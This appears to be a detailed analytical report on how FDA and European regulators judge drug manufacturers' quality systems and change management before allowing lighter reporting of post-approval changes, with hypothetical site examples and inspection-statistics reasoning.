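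Forty-five submissions led to 111 assessments because a medicine often passes through several sites. If the 95% pass rate covers all 111, about five or six sites failed. A company gets the same relief throughout only if every relevant site passes. If there are three sites and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 14%.

Ward presents the result as encouraging and calls a request for flexibility "low-risk, high-reward" for manufacturers with strong quality systems. The advice is mostly fair, because if FDA resists, a company can accept the usual category and report its changes as it would have without asking. But the company still spends time on the justification, and a prolonged dispute could delay approval.

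The 95% pass rate is weak evidence about quality systems in general, because companies choose whether to apply and know more about their own sites than FDA does. A manager whose site has just had a bad inspection is unlikely to volunteer it for an assessment. Applicants can also afford the scientific work, and they probably have better quality departments than average. The pass rate among all sites could be much lower.

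The figure also doesn't show whether the test is demanding. The pass rate could be high because only excellent sites applied, or because the test is lenient and fails only sites with serious documented problems. The rule about uncertainty makes leniency more likely. It's also unclear how FDA counted companies that withdrew their proposals. If it excluded sites that dropped out before it finished assessing them, the success rate among all applicants is below 95%. Even if a site passes, its company may not get the category it wanted, because the science may be inadequate.

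FDA could learn more without much new inspection work. Since the assessment relies largely on existing records, the Office of Quality Surveillance could run it on a random sample of sites that never applied and compare the results with those of applicants. It could also publish what happened after it granted lighter categories, such as how many of the changes led to defects or recalls. Its monitoring tool already collects some of the necessary information. Without such comparisons, the 95% shows at most that companies confident enough to apply have usually satisfied FDA's assessors.

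### Why no generic maker has applied

Ward presented these figures at a workshop for generic drug makers, so FDA evidently wants them to take part, but the presentation doesn't explain why none has. At least some generic makers seem interested, since Teva's head of quality co-sponsored the One Voice of Quality proposals. The figures are also not evidence that generic makers have poor quality systems, because FDA has not assessed any of their sites under a generic application.

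Cost is probably part of the reason, because a company has to study its process to justify an unusual reporting category, and a generic that competes mainly on price may never earn back the money spent on those studies. Many generics are also ordinary tablets and capsules, for which the SUPAC guidances already recommend lighter categories for some common changes. Biologics are harder to characterize and more sensitive to small differences in how a site makes them, so their makers face more restrictions that could be eased.

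FDA's procedures also give companies reasons not to propose established conditions. If a company adds them to a generic application during review, FDA may treat them as an unsolicited amendment and move its target date for a decision. Few generic makers would risk that when several competitors hope to launch at the same time. When a company submits a proposal for a medicine already on sale, reviewers may notice that an old part of the application falls short of current standards, for example because it sets no limit for a particular impurity. FDA allows reviewers to ask for an update, so a company with a twenty-year-old product may prefer not to submit a proposal.

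Suppliers can also be an obstacle. Many companies buy their active ingredient from a supplier that describes its process in a drug master file, a confidential document that FDA can read but the customer generally can't. The customer can propose established conditions for the ingredient only if the supplier shares enough information to justify them. A generic maker can avoid this problem by limiting its request to the steps it performs itself, such as blending and compression, so this problem can't be the whole explanation.

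Reduced reporting could still save manufacturers months of waiting. FDA's review goals for generics come from agreements under the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA), in which companies pay fees and the agency commits to deadlines. The proposed agreement for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, *GDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Program Enhancements Fiscal Years 2028-2032*, would commit FDA to acting on 90% of standard PASs within six months, or within ten if it needs an inspection first. A CBE-30 would cut the wait to 30 days, which could matter a great deal to a manufacturer that needs larger batches during a shortage.

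The proposed agreement contains no commitment on established conditions or PQS assessments, so it gives generic makers no new reason to apply. One provision could help indirectly by letting a US site that is expanding to make a new generic request a routine inspection, if it hasn't had one in the previous three fiscal years and isn't in serious trouble with FDA. The site would have to ask 9 to 24 months before the planned submission. For 90% of the requests it accepts, FDA would aim to classify the inspection result before the submission arrives. That would give assessors recent evidence about sites they have few records on, but it wouldn't help with the many generics that companies make abroad. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in August that the terms could change after public meetings in September, and Congress has to pass legislation before the current program expires on September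 30, 2027.

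## How European inspectors judge a site's handling of changes

European regulators are trying a more direct method than FDA's, in which an inspector visits the site and looks at how it handled particular changes. The inspector works from a checklist in PIC/S's *How to Evaluate and Demonstrate the Effectiveness of a Pharmaceutical Quality System* (PI 054-1, 2021).

PIC/S's QRM specialists chose the checklist's topic at a meeting in Taipei in September 2018, with advice from an industry representative. ICH was then finishing its Q12 guideline, and PIC/S (2019) expected the checklist to matter most at companies "seeking regulatory relief for change management". RAPS reported that national inspectorates, including FDA, would try a draft for six months. The final version took effect on 15 July 2021.

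PI 054-1 covers only the change management part of the PQS and adds no GMP requirements. PIC/S's GMP guide already tells companies to use QRM to evaluate a change before making it, and to check afterward that the change worked. The checklist in PI 054-1 describes, in four stages, how a site does this well.

A hypothetical example shows what an inspector might find at each stage. Two sites make the same kind of tablet with magnesium stearate, a lubricant that stops the powder from sticking to the tablet press. Their supplier announces that it will close in nine months. Both sites find a new supplier whose lubricant meets the same specification but is finer. The finer lubricant coats the other ingredients more thoroughly, which can make the tablets softer and slower to dissolve.

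### The proposal

The record of a change should explain what prompted it, what evidence supports it and what the site hopes to achieve. Inspectors check that the right experts took part, along with any outside company that hires the site to make its medicine. They also check whether anyone considered how the change affects other products and sites, and what the company has told regulators.

At the careful site, a buyer files the proposal two weeks after the supplier's announcement and lists all four products that contain the lubricant. A scientist notices that colleagues have proposed blending one of these products for longer. Longer blending spreads the lubricant more thoroughly, so the two changes together could slow dissolution even if neither would do so alone. The site postpones the longer blending. PIC/S specifically wants inspectors to look for this kind of check on simultaneous changes,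 which partly answers the objection that small changes add up. The check offers less protection when the changes are years apart.

The hasty site opens its record seven months after the announcement, when the old lubricant is running out. The form lists "new supplier" as the reason and names only one of the four affected products. Only the purchasing department has signed it. An inspector can find the other three by looking up which recipes contain the lubricant.

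Inspectors also look at proposed changes that a site rejected. If operators ask for a new filter because the current one sheds fibers, and managers refuse to buy it, the record should justify the refusal and explain how the site will control the remaining risk. Otherwise a site could keep its change records tidy by avoiding difficult changes.

### The risk assessment

Many sites classify changes as minor, major or critical. PIC/S accepts a short impact assessment for a simple, low-risk change, but a complex or significant one needs a fuller analysis of what might go wrong. A change should reduce risk where possible. At a minimum, it should not lower the medicine's quality or safety or make the process more variable.

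The careful site classifies the new lubricant as a major change because lubricants can affect dissolution. Its team finds a warning about particle size in an old development report and measures the new powder. Nobody has data on such a fine grade, so the team also makes some small trial batches. The assessment lists two controls: the dissolution test the site already runs on every batch, and a particle-size limit it needs to add for deliveries.

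The hasty site calls the change minor. Under "effect on quality" somebody has written "none, same specification". The classification follows the site's procedure, which treats every new supplier as minor if the material meets the specification. PIC/S tells inspectors to check preset rules like this one as well as individual classifications. A bad rule is worse than a careless form because it has probably led the site to misclassify many other changes, and it may have led the company to choose reporting categories that were not strict enough.

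### Planning and implementation

The risk assessment should determine how quickly the site makes the change and how closely it watches the results. Before starting, the site should decide what data to collect and what results would count as success. PIC/S suggests extra sampling and statistics such as the process capability index, Cpk, which measures how far a process stays from its limits. When only a lower limit matters, the formula is:

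Cpk = (average − lower limit) ÷ (3 × standard deviation)

Suppose each tablet must release at least 80% of its drug within 30 minutes. With the old lubricant, the average is 92% and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, so Cpk is 12 ÷ 6 = 2. With the new one, the average falls to 88% and the standard deviation rises to 2.5, so Cpk is 8 ÷ 7.5, or about 1.1. If the results follow a normal distribution, about 7 tablets in 10,000 miss the limit with the new lubricant, compared with one in a billion with the old one. A test of a few dozen tablets would probably find no failures with either lubricant.

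The careful site requires a Cpk of at least 1.33 and takes extra samples from the first ten batches. As an interim control, it also saves its remaining stock of the old lubricant for the product most sensitive to dissolution. PIC/S expects such controls when a site faces risks before or during a change. The quality unit approves the plan in writing before production starts, and the site tells the marketing authorization holder, which may have to notify regulators.

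The hasty site makes three batches, then records the results as "acceptable" without having defined the word. The quality unit's approval is dated two days after the first batch. An inspector can find both problems by comparing dates, even with little knowledge of lubricants.

### The review of effectiveness

Before a site closes the change record, it should compare the results with its original criteria and explain any shortfall. It should also decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and set a period for monitoring unintended effects. Staff then update the risk assessment and operating instructions with what they learned. After that, the site keeps monitoring the change through complaints and regular product quality reviews.

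At the careful site, Cpk is only 1.1, so the team keeps the record open. It opens a second change to shorten the blending time, and the next batches reach 1.5. The site stores some of these tablets and tests them for two years to check whether they dissolve more slowly as they age. An inspector may learn more from this record than from the record of a change that went perfectly, because it shows how staff react to a disappointing result.

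The hasty site closes its record the day after the third batch passes. Eleven months later, its product quality review shows that the tablets are dissolving more slowly. The review doesn't mention the new lubricant, so nobody connects it to the slower dissolution.

### How much the checklist can show

PIC/S's conclusion that following the guidance "should provide sufficient evidence" of an effective change management system seems too generous. The guidance gives no scores or pass mark, and inspectors must judge for themselves what words such as "adequate" and "timely" mean. A site can also have good procedures but lack the knowledge to foresee a problem, like the company that bought its tablet from a competitor without getting the development reports. The checklist includes a question about whether a risk assessment used current knowledge of the product, but an inspector may not know what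 is missing either.

PIC/S encourages companies to use the checklist when they write their own procedures. This should improve how they manage changes, but it also helps a mediocre site produce the paperwork that inspectors expect. The review stage is probably the hardest to fake, because the inspector can compare the site's conclusions with later batches and complaints.

### The European pilot

The European Union had to change its variations rules to allow for ICH Q12 tools such as the PLCM document. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1701* (2024) lets companies rely on such tools for certain changes if the relevant authority agrees. The Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025), which took effect on 15 January 2026, contain the details.

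A company that wants a PLCM document must request it through a Type II variation. The sites the document covers must comply with GMP and have a PQS that manages changes effectively, according to EMA's *Questions and answers on the use of Product Lifecycle Management (PLCM) document* (2026). European regulators had no agreed way to judge whether a PQS does this, so EMA's working group of inspectors started a pilot in March 2026. EMA's *Pharmaceutical quality system (PQS) effectiveness pilot project* sets out the pilot's aims and rules.

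Manufacturers in the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) can volunteer their sites, whether or not they want a PLCM document. A company that holds a marketing authorization can nominate an EEA site if it plans to submit a PLCM document that relies on the site's PQS. National inspectorates also choose sites from their inspection plans. O'Donnell (2026), in *The Implementation of ICH Q12 in the EEA*, encourages inspectorates to include routine inspections, which help avoid bias. If only volunteers took part, the results would have the same weakness as FDA's 95% pass rate.

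The pilot covers sites that make finished medicines, sterile or not, and sites that make biological active substances. Some other sites, such as those that make chemical active substances or only test medicines, can take part if they are linked to a planned PLCM document. EMA excludes makers of medical gases, radioactive medicines and advanced therapies (treatments based on genes, cells or tissues).

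Sites with known compliance problems are also excluded, including those with a restricted GMP certificate or a statement of non-compliance and those under "compliance management". *Compliance Management Process* (Turley, 2026) describes this as a stage at which a regulator tells a company to address the regulator's concerns immediately to avoid regulatory action. It makes sense not to offer such sites regulatory flexibility, but including a few when testing the checklist could have shown inspectors whether it distinguishes bad change management from good.

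### One day at the site

If no routine inspection is due, a pilot visit lasts half a day or a day and may involve a single inspector, who looks only at change management. Otherwise, the pilot is part of a longer routine inspection. The inspectorate charges its usual fees and may invite assessors, the officials who review variations, to join the visit.

The inspector reads the site's change procedures and forms, then examines particular changes and their risk assessments, including some that did not affect the marketing authorization and that regulators would not normally hear about. Product quality reviews show what the site noticed later. O'Donnell says inspectors should judge the process as a whole against the four stages, without checking every change against every item.

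That is realistic for such a short visit, but it limits what the inspector can find. Suppose a site has put 3 of its 300 changes in the wrong category. An inspector who picks ten records at random has about a one-in-ten chance of seeing any of the three. Choosing the riskiest changes improves the odds, and a bad procedure is easier to find than an isolated mistake because it affects many records.

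After each visit, the lead inspectorate sends a short completed questionnaire to the group coordinating the pilot. In it, the inspectorate describes the site, the scope of the inspection, the work involved and any deficiencies, and states whether the inspectors verified that the PQS managed changes effectively. The inspectors also say whether they would use the PIC/S checklist again and whether it belongs in the EU's common inspection procedures.

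This should show whether the method is practical. It will be less useful for checking whether the verdicts are right, because O'Donnell's outline doesn't include sending two inspectors separately to the same site or tracking how the site's later changes turn out.

Applications close on 31 December 2026, and inspections may continue until 1 March 2027. EMA had published no interim results on the pilot's page by June 2026. In May, O'Donnell said that three companies had signaled they would volunteer and that inspections had not yet begun.

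### From the inspector to the assessor

Inspectors visit the site, but assessors decide whether to accept a variation, and they may work for an agency in another country. Suppose an Irish inspector is impressed by how the careful site handled the new lubricant, and a Spanish assessor later receives a PLCM document that covers the site. The assessor can see that the site has a GMP certificate, but the certificate does not show whether the site's change management is excellent or barely acceptable, or whether the inspector looked at it closely.

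EMA's inspectors and assessors began discussing this in 2024. They wanted a simple solution, and the pilot tests one based on the existing PIC/S checklist and GMP certificate. Inspectors could state on the certificate that the site's PQS manages changes effectively. Alternatively, they could put the finding in their report, which has room for an explanation, but the assessor would then have to obtain and read it.

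A statement on the certificate is easier to use, but its absence would be ambiguous because the inspector might have found the PQS ineffective or might not have assessed it. Customers could start avoiding sites without the statement, even sites that have never asked for a PLCM document. Inspectorates could reduce this problem by recording "not assessed" as a separate result.

The regulators have not agreed on any wording. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for agreeing on an approach. The trade news item *EMA's Plans for the next three Years* reports that an earlier plan had set the target at the last quarter of 2025. Pilot inspections can continue until March 2027, so the group will either miss its new target or reach agreement before it has all the results.

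O'Donnell also lists an undecided question about what should happen when inspectors judge a site's PQS ineffective in managing changes. Regulators could refuse the PLCM document and leave the site under the ordinary rules. However, O'Donnell notes that an effective PQS is itself a GMP requirement, so an ineffective one is arguably a breach of GMP. The hasty site's records would justify some deficiencies, which inspectors in the pilot record in the normal way. Taking away its certificate could interrupt the supply of medicines that are still safe. If every adverse finding put the certificate at risk, inspectors might hesitate to make one, and companies would have good reason not to volunteer.

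The pilot can include a site in a third country if a European inspectorate already plans to visit it. It excludes sites in countries that have a mutual recognition agreement with the EU, such as the United States, Japan or Switzerland, where European regulators rely on the local inspectors. Under the US agreement, they have also been able to rely on FDA's inspections in third countries since October 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025). This avoids duplicate visits, but a foreign inspection that establishes GMP compliance may not show how well the site manages changes. EMA has discussed this problem with its partners.

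### What European companies gain

For now, a European site with an effective PQS doesn't get lighter reporting categories through a PLCM document. The Commission's guidelines contain codes for changes made "in line with an approved PLCM", including Type IA variations. EMA presented these codes to companies on 13 January 2026, in its *New Variations Guidelines webinar for MAH (human)* (2026). But in answers adopted six days later, EMA told companies not to use the codes until it provides further guidance.

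Until then, the ordinary classification applies even if the PLCM document gives a different type. If a company's document lists a wider blending-time range as Type IA but the guidelines classify it as Type IB, the company must file a Type IB variation. The document must say that the guidelines take precedence.

Kevin O'Donnell is on secondment from Ireland's medicines regulator to Japan's. Giving a personal view in Dublin in May 2026, he said that companies would gain "predictability & certainty" from the PLCM document, not fewer submissions. A company could use one document to manage a medicine in several regions and would know in advance which details are binding.

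That has some value for a company that sells the same tablet in dozens of countries, but it is much less than the One Voice of Quality campaign wanted. The company has to prepare a Type II variation, and its sites may need an extra inspection, yet its later changes go through the same procedures as before. EMA says that companies don't need a PLCM document to manage a medicine effectively in the EU. Perhaps few companies will apply before the codes become available.

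European companies can get lighter reporting in other ways. As in the United States, they can agree in advance on a protocol for a future change. Introducing the protocol takes a Type II variation, but the company may then be able to report the change itself as Type IA or IB. The revised guidelines also moved many changes to lighter types. For example, adding a laboratory that performs chemical or microbiological tests on a biological active substance can now be Type IA instead of Type IB. A company qualifies for the lighter type by meeting the conditions for the particular change, without a special assessment of its PQS.

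### How the European method differs from FDA's

The two methods use different evidence and currently offer different benefits.

| | FDA | European pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main evidence | Inspection reports, defect reports and other files | Procedures and change records examined at the site |
| Subject | The whole PQS | Change management |
| Starting point | A company requests unusually light reporting | A company or inspectorate nominates a site |
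| Extra time at the site | None | Half a day or a day, unless part of a routine inspection |
| Possible benefit | A lighter reporting category | Use of a PLCM document under the ordinary variation types |

The inspector with the change records can better judge how the site behaves when nobody has reviewed a change in advance, which is what matters most for reduced reporting. At the hasty site, the inspector would see the late approval and the bad classification rule even though no patient had complained. FDA's files might show neither, and FDA could then give the site the benefit of the doubt.

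FDA's files have the advantage of covering several years and medicines already on sale. If the slower tablets led to complaints or a field alert, an FDA assessor could find them without relying on the records the site chose to show. A site that can prepare for a one-day visit can't easily remove a pattern of old defects from those files. FDA's PQS assessor also sits on the same review team as the people judging the science, so FDA doesn't need a certificate to pass the finding between them.

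A short European report on a site's change management would give FDA information that its files often lack. European inspectors could in turn use defect reports to choose which changes to examine, starting with those made shortly before complaints began to rise.

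## How inspections check changes that were not approved in advance

FDA inspectors look at a site's changes during inspections carried out for other reasons. The agency has no special visit for change management like the one in the European pilot. Inspectors follow written instructions called compliance programs. Program 7356.002 covers routine inspections of sites that make medicines, and 7356.002F covers sites that make active ingredients. Inspectors use 7346.832 before FDA approves an application and 7356.843 after approval. According to FDA's *Drug Compliance Programs*, these instructions do not bind the agency or the public, so an inspector may take another approach that satisfies the law.

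### What inspectors have to cover

FDA divides a site's work into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labeling, and laboratory control. Under FDA's *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), a routine inspection covers at least two of them. One must be the quality system, which largely corresponds to the PQS, so inspectors look at change management on every routine visit. They check that the site documented, evaluated and approved its changes and considered whether to revalidate the process. Inspections of the other five systems also cover changes, such as those to equipment or laboratory methods, but inspectors choose which of these systems to examine.

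FDA revised this program in October 2022 to add elements of ICH Q9, Q10 and Q12, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA addresses alternative inspection tools, expectations for nitrosamine assessments in updated CPGs* (2022). Inspectors may now also record good practices that go beyond GMP, and FDA may use this information to justify more flexible oversight. A note by the law firm Covington, *FDA Introduces Focus on Quality Maturity Metrics in Preapproval and Surveillance Inspections* (2022), mentions a worry that inspectors would also treat a lack of such practices as a fault.

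A rule in the 2017 text should limit that risk. Every objection on a Form 483 must relate to a legal requirement, and inspectors can't use FDA guidance to justify an objection. But this means an inspector can't object to a site that merely complies with GMP, though they can praise one that exceeds it. The inspection report may therefore show little sign that a PQS is mediocre, which is one reason FDA can lack evidence when it later assesses a PQS.

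The instructions for active ingredients are more specific about changes. Under FDA's *Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Process Inspection* (2025), inspectors check that experts reviewed each change, that the site approved it before making it, and that someone later evaluated whether it worked. A separate item covers reporting. The site often sells its ingredient to other companies that hold the approvals for the finished medicines, and it must tell them about changes to established conditions so that they can file the right submission.

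Unlike routine inspections, preapproval inspections are meant to establish whether a site can make a new medicine as the application describes. FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), in use since August 10, organizes the inspection work by objective. The table compares this program with the routine ones.

| Inspection | Covered every time | Covered according to risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine (7356.002) | Quality system, including change control, and at least one other system | Choice of other systems and depth of coverage |
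| Active ingredients (7356.002F) | The same, plus whether customers learn of changes | The same |
| Preapproval (7346.832) | Changes and problems during development, the proposed process, its match with the application, reliability of the data | General procedures for managing changes, sampling and testing, protection against contamination |

FDA calls the evaluation of change management an important part of assessing applications that propose established conditions, but inspectors don't have to examine a site's general change procedures on every preapproval visit. To decide whether to do so, they consider risk factors, such as whether anyone has inspected the procedures before, whether the quality system has changed since, and whether earlier inspections found deficiencies. They always look at changes connected with the new medicine, which gives them at least a few examples of how the site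 handles changes.

When they do examine the general procedures, they also audit how the site applies them to medicines it already sells. They check that staff consider whether a change calls for a new or revised established condition, and that the site has a procedure for choosing the reporting category. This comes closer than anything in the 2017 routine program to checking the decision that reduced reporting depends on.

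Most early requests for lighter reporting involved biologics. Inspectors use a separate program for many biologics, FDA's *Prelicense and Preapproval Inspections of CDER-Regulated Biological Product Manufacturers* (2026).

FDA may decide that it needs no preapproval inspection. Reviewers consider the site's history and the difficulty of the manufacturing process. They can also use reports from trusted foreign regulators, request records or examine the site by video. Records are enough to check whether a risk assessment exists and who signed it, but they are less useful for noticing that a machine on the factory floor differs from the one in the file.

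### Following a reported change through the site

Taken together, the items in these programs suggest a route from the company's report of a change to the evidence behind it, although none of the programs specifies which document an inspector should open first.

Suppose the tablet maker in FDA's blender example has listed its batch size increase from 200 kg to 600 kg in its annual report. An inspector visits a year later and asks for the change record. The record should give the reason for the change and show that suitable experts reviewed it. The inspector also checks that the quality unit approved the change before the site made its first 600 kg batch.

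The inspector next reads the risk assessment, which should consider what could go wrong at the larger scale and whether the site needed to validate the process again. According to the record, staff took ten samples from different parts of the blender and found the active ingredient evenly spread. But the inspector finds twelve results in the laboratory's own files. Two samples from one corner had failed, and an analyst took two more and reported those instead. A failed result can have an innocent explanation, but the site should have investigated it. Inspectors always check raw data in preapproval inspections. On a routine visit, they are more likely to find the missing results if they have chosen to cover the laboratory.

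Finally, the inspector reads the batch records, in which operators write down what they did. The approved mixing time is 15 to 25 minutes, but for most of the 600 kg batches the operators have written 30, because the larger load was slow to mix. If this had happened once, it would be a deviation for the site to investigate. Since it happens regularly, the site has changed its process. Widening the time range requires a CBE-30, which the company never filed. It had categorized the first change correctly but did not recognize the longer mixing time as a second change.

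No reviewer could have discovered this from the annual report, which correctly describes the increase in scale. FDA tells preapproval inspectors to follow up when operators work around their instructions, because this may be a sign of a badly designed process or poor training. Such workarounds are also useful evidence when inspecting the manufacture of medicines already on the market.

### Looking for changes that nobody reported

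An inspector who follows only the reported changes can't find a change that the company left out. To find unreported changes, the inspector has to start with what the site is doing now and compare it with what FDA has on file.

An inspector would naturally start with the site's change log. It might contain an entry for a new coating machine, marked "no report needed" because the machine has the same capacity as the old one. The inspector asks how the two machines work and learns that they apply the coating in different ways, so the replacement may have needed a supplement. The inspector can then read a few other entries marked "no report needed" to find out whether the site made one mistake or has a bad rule for deciding which changes to report.

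Some changes are never logged. For example, a mechanic might fit a finer screen to a mill because the usual one is out of stock, without thinking of it as a change. The inspector might notice the new screen in the maintenance records, or might see that particles became smaller that month in the product review that the site must carry out at least once a year. Inspectors can also use the previous inspection report, since FDA tells its staff to compare current operations with the last full inspection. Significant new equipment or technology is a reason to make the next inspection a full one.

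The postapproval inspection program deals most directly with unreported changes. An older version (FDA, 2003) mainly required inspectors to check that manufacturing changes complied with GMP and that the company had documented all of them in supplements or annual reports. Under the current program, FDA may consider official action if established conditions are missing from an application, according to Pink Sheet's *What The FDA Looks For When Inspecting Sites Soon After Approving Drugs*. A company that keeps its list of established conditions short to avoid reporting changes therefore takes some risk.

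These inspections take place soon after approval, so they can catch a company that started production with a different process from the one in its application. A company that gradually departs from its application over ten years is more likely to face a routine inspection, where the inspector has less reason to compare the current process with the application.

That inspector may also lack the necessary documents. Before a routine inspection, FDA staff prepare a dossier on the site. FDA's 2017 description of the dossier, which isn't exhaustive, lists inspection history, recalls, shortages, complaints, defect reports and products, but not annual reports or supplements. Without these, an inspector can judge whether the site assessed a change well, but not whether the company reported it. A contractor may make forty medicines for a dozen companies, so looking up every application during the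 visit would take too long. It would help if the dossier listed the changes reported for each product since the last inspection, which FDA already receives.

Active ingredients pose a further problem because the site that makes a change usually isn't the one that reports it. For example, a supplier may switch to a different solvent in the last step of its process and document the change well, but describe it to customers as a "minor process improvement". The customers may then file nothing. An inspector at the supplier can read the supplier's letter to customers, but an inspector at the tablet factory sees only an ingredient that still meets its specification. Someone has to compare the findings from both sites, which may be on different continents.

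When inspectors find a change that the company should have reported, they record it under its own heading, separately from GMP problems. FDA's 2025 program for active ingredients still included this instruction. The separation is logical because a company can manage a change well without filing it on time, and vice versa. Under reduced reporting, however, a site loses its lighter categories when inspectors' findings lead to an OAI classification, which in a routine inspection depends on GMP. A harmless unreported change might therefore not affect the classification, even though it is a good reason to doubt that the company can be trusted to choose its own categories.

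Filing problems and GMP problems often occur together. A site that misses a filing because nobody assessed the change has also broken its own procedure, which is a GMP matter.

### When FDA rejects a change already in use

FDA has the most control over a change when it receives a supplement. It can stop a CBE-30 change during the 30-day wait, and if it disapproves the change later, it may order the company to stop distribution.

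The value of the later order depends on how fast FDA decides. A site might make two batches a week, each of 2 million tablets, and start selling the changed product on day 31. If FDA rejects the change six months after receiving the supplement, the site could already have distributed 42 batches, or 84 million tablets, over about 21 weeks. The order stops further shipments but does nothing about the tablets patients have already taken. A cautious company can hold its stock until FDA decides, but then it loses the time it hoped to save.

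Annual reports give FDA even less control because there is no supplement to disapprove. A reviewer who disagrees with a listed change has to argue that it belonged in a stricter category or that the site broke GMP rules in making it. When FDA moves a change from a CBE-30 to the annual report, it therefore loses both advance notice and its simplest way to reject the change.

Waiting until an inspection to check a change is tolerable if FDA would almost never reject the change. It is harder to justify when the company must use judgment to choose the reporting category, because the inspector is then the first outsider to question that choice.

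### How old the evidence may be

Until 2012, FDA had to inspect US manufacturing sites every two years, while foreign sites had no comparable schedule. Congress then told the agency to choose which sites to inspect, both US and foreign, according to risk. FDA says it formalized this process in 2015. The reform ended an arbitrary distinction, since a badly run factory is equally dangerous in Ohio and abroad. But it also removed the fixed interval, so a site that looks safe can now go a long time between visits. The proposed fee agreement for generic drugs includes a provision for US sites that have had no routine inspection in three fiscal years.

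The delay matters more for a site with reduced reporting. For example, FDA might inspect a site once and then again four years later. Eighteen months after the first inspection, the agency uses the report from it to help decide that the site has an effective PQS, and grants lighter reporting categories. The company then uses those categories for two and a half years before inspectors return, so the only inspection in that period's record took place before it had them. If the site makes 300 changes a year, it makes 1,200 between the two inspections. An inspector who reads the records for 30 of those changes on the second visit checks 2.5% of them.

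FDA also allows an abbreviated inspection of a site that makes active ingredients if the site has a sustained record of acceptable compliance, strong risk management and no significant quality defects. Inspectors then cover only two or three of the six systems. They always include the quality system and should rotate the others. If they covered only one other system per inspection and came every four years, covering all five would take 20 years.

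A company's good reputation can reduce both the reports it sends and the time inspectors spend checking what it didn't send. There is a sound reason for each. FDA has a limited number of inspectors, and sending them repeatedly to the best sites while a poor one waits would be wasteful. But the usual defense of lighter reporting is that inspectors will look at the changes afterward, which is less convincing if the best sites also get the shortest and least frequent inspections.

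Quality systems can deteriorate between inspections. A new owner may cut the quality department by a third, or the one engineer who understands the coating process may retire. In the preapproval program, FDA treats major changes in management, corporate structure or the quality system as a reason to look again at how the site develops its products. That helps only if a new application names the site and FDA decides to inspect, so a takeover in a year with no new applications might not lead to an inspection.

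Between inspections, FDA has other sources of information. Defect reports, complaints and recalls can lead to a for-cause inspection, which responds to a particular event, and the agency's monitoring tool may detect a worsening trend. Most of these signals appear only after something has gone wrong with a medicine on the market. FDA can also request records without visiting the site. Once a year, it could ask each site with lighter reporting categories for its full change log, pick twenty entries and request the files. This would cost far less than an inspection, and the evidence would be at most a year old, but FDA would still miss changes the site never logged.

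### How a site loses lighter reporting

FDA's MAPP 5018.3 includes a procedure for sites whose PQS no longer manages changes well, which European regulators still lack. FDA states the main condition in the letter approving a company's reduced reporting. If FDA classifies a site as OAI, the company should report changes there under the ordinary rules, not the PLCM document, until FDA tells the site that the concerns have been resolved.

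Suppose FDA has granted the request in the earlier injectable medicine example, so the company's site and its contractor's site may both increase batch size under a CBE-30. On a routine visit to the contractor, inspectors find that it started using several new pieces of equipment before its quality unit had approved them. They also find complaints that nobody investigated. FDA initially classifies the inspection as OAI.

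FDA's Office of Manufacturing Quality, part of the agency's compliance staff, then considers whether the findings affect the contractor's ability to manage changes. If the problem had been found in a postapproval inspection, the Office of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Assessment, whose staff also review applications, would do this instead. Once the OAI classification is final, the responsible office places an alert on the site in FDA's computer system. Other staff use the alert to find every application with established conditions at that site.

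FDA sends the contractor a letter stating concerns about its "ability to effectively manage changes to approved products". The contractor should tell every company whose approved medicines it makes. Those companies return to the ordinary categories for changes at the contractor's site, so increasing the batch size there requires a PAS again. At a company's own site, which has no such problems, the same increase still requires only a CBE-30.

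If the company overlooks this and files a CBE-30 for the contractor, FDA staff reclassify the supplement and inform the company if the product is a new drug or a biologic. A generic drug maker has to resubmit the supplement in the right category.

The penalty is fairly mild because the contractor loses only the extra flexibility. Like any other site with an OAI classification, it can still make ordinary minor changes without prior approval and list them in the annual report. A mild penalty seems right for a condition attached to a privilege, and it avoids stopping the supply of a medicine merely because a site no longer deserves special treatment.

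### Weak points in the withdrawal procedure

The company is responsible for keeping track of its sites, and FDA's approval letter directs it to a public database of inspection results. The contractor is also supposed to warn the company, but a contractor in trouble has little reason to do so quickly. Under MAPP 5018.3, FDA writes to the company only after receiving a supplement in the wrong category. Since the agency has just listed all the affected applications, it could easily notify their holders at the same time.

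A company may not know that its site has lost its reporting privileges. This matters most for changes that the PLCM document allows in the annual report. For example, a new upper limit on the filling weight of a vial might normally need a CBE-30 but go in the annual report at a trusted site. An unaware company would make the change and send FDA nothing for months, so FDA would have no supplement to reclassify. The procedure is therefore least reliable for the lightest reporting category, where FDA relies most on the company.

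The two standard letters also apply in different circumstances. The approval letter applies to any OAI classification, but the warning to the site is for cases in which FDA has concerns about how the site handles changes. A site that manages changes well might still receive an OAI classification because of mold in a filling room. The company's approval letter would then require it to return to the ordinary categories, but the site might have no warning to pass on. A prudent company would follow the approval letter and check the database.

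FDA considers the site's change management when it makes the initial classification, but it sends the letter and looks for affected applications only after the classification is final, so the company can keep using the lighter categories until then. Preapproval inspections may not trigger the procedure. FDA tells inspectors not to enter a potential OAI alert for a site based on serious faults found while looking only at a new medicine. They can extend the inspection to medicines already on sale, and a bad result there would count.

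The threshold is probably the largest weakness, because most sites are never close to an OAI classification. FDA typically finds over 90% to 95% of drug manufacturers compliant, according to *Understanding CGMP Inspections and 483s*, a presentation by one of the agency's inspection experts (Pitts, 2023). A site with sloppy risk assessments and late approvals may well receive the milder "voluntary action indicated" classification and keep its reporting relief.

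The 95% pass rate of FDA's PQS assessments is about the same as Pitts's figure for manufacturers in general passing an ordinary inspection. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the groups and the tests are different, but it adds to the doubt about how demanding the assessment is.

FDA's documents allow it to act before it classifies an inspection as Official Action Indicated (OAI). Its 2021 draft guidance says that inspection findings that raise concern about change management may require changes to established conditions, reporting categories or protocols agreed in advance, until the pharmaceutical quality system is acceptable again. The guidance does not limit this to OAI inspections. The 2024 procedure also mentions that FDA may ask a company to submit a supplement modifying its established conditions. But the detailed steps, the computer alert and the standard letters all depend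 on an OAI classification, and staff are more likely to act when the steps are already laid out for them.

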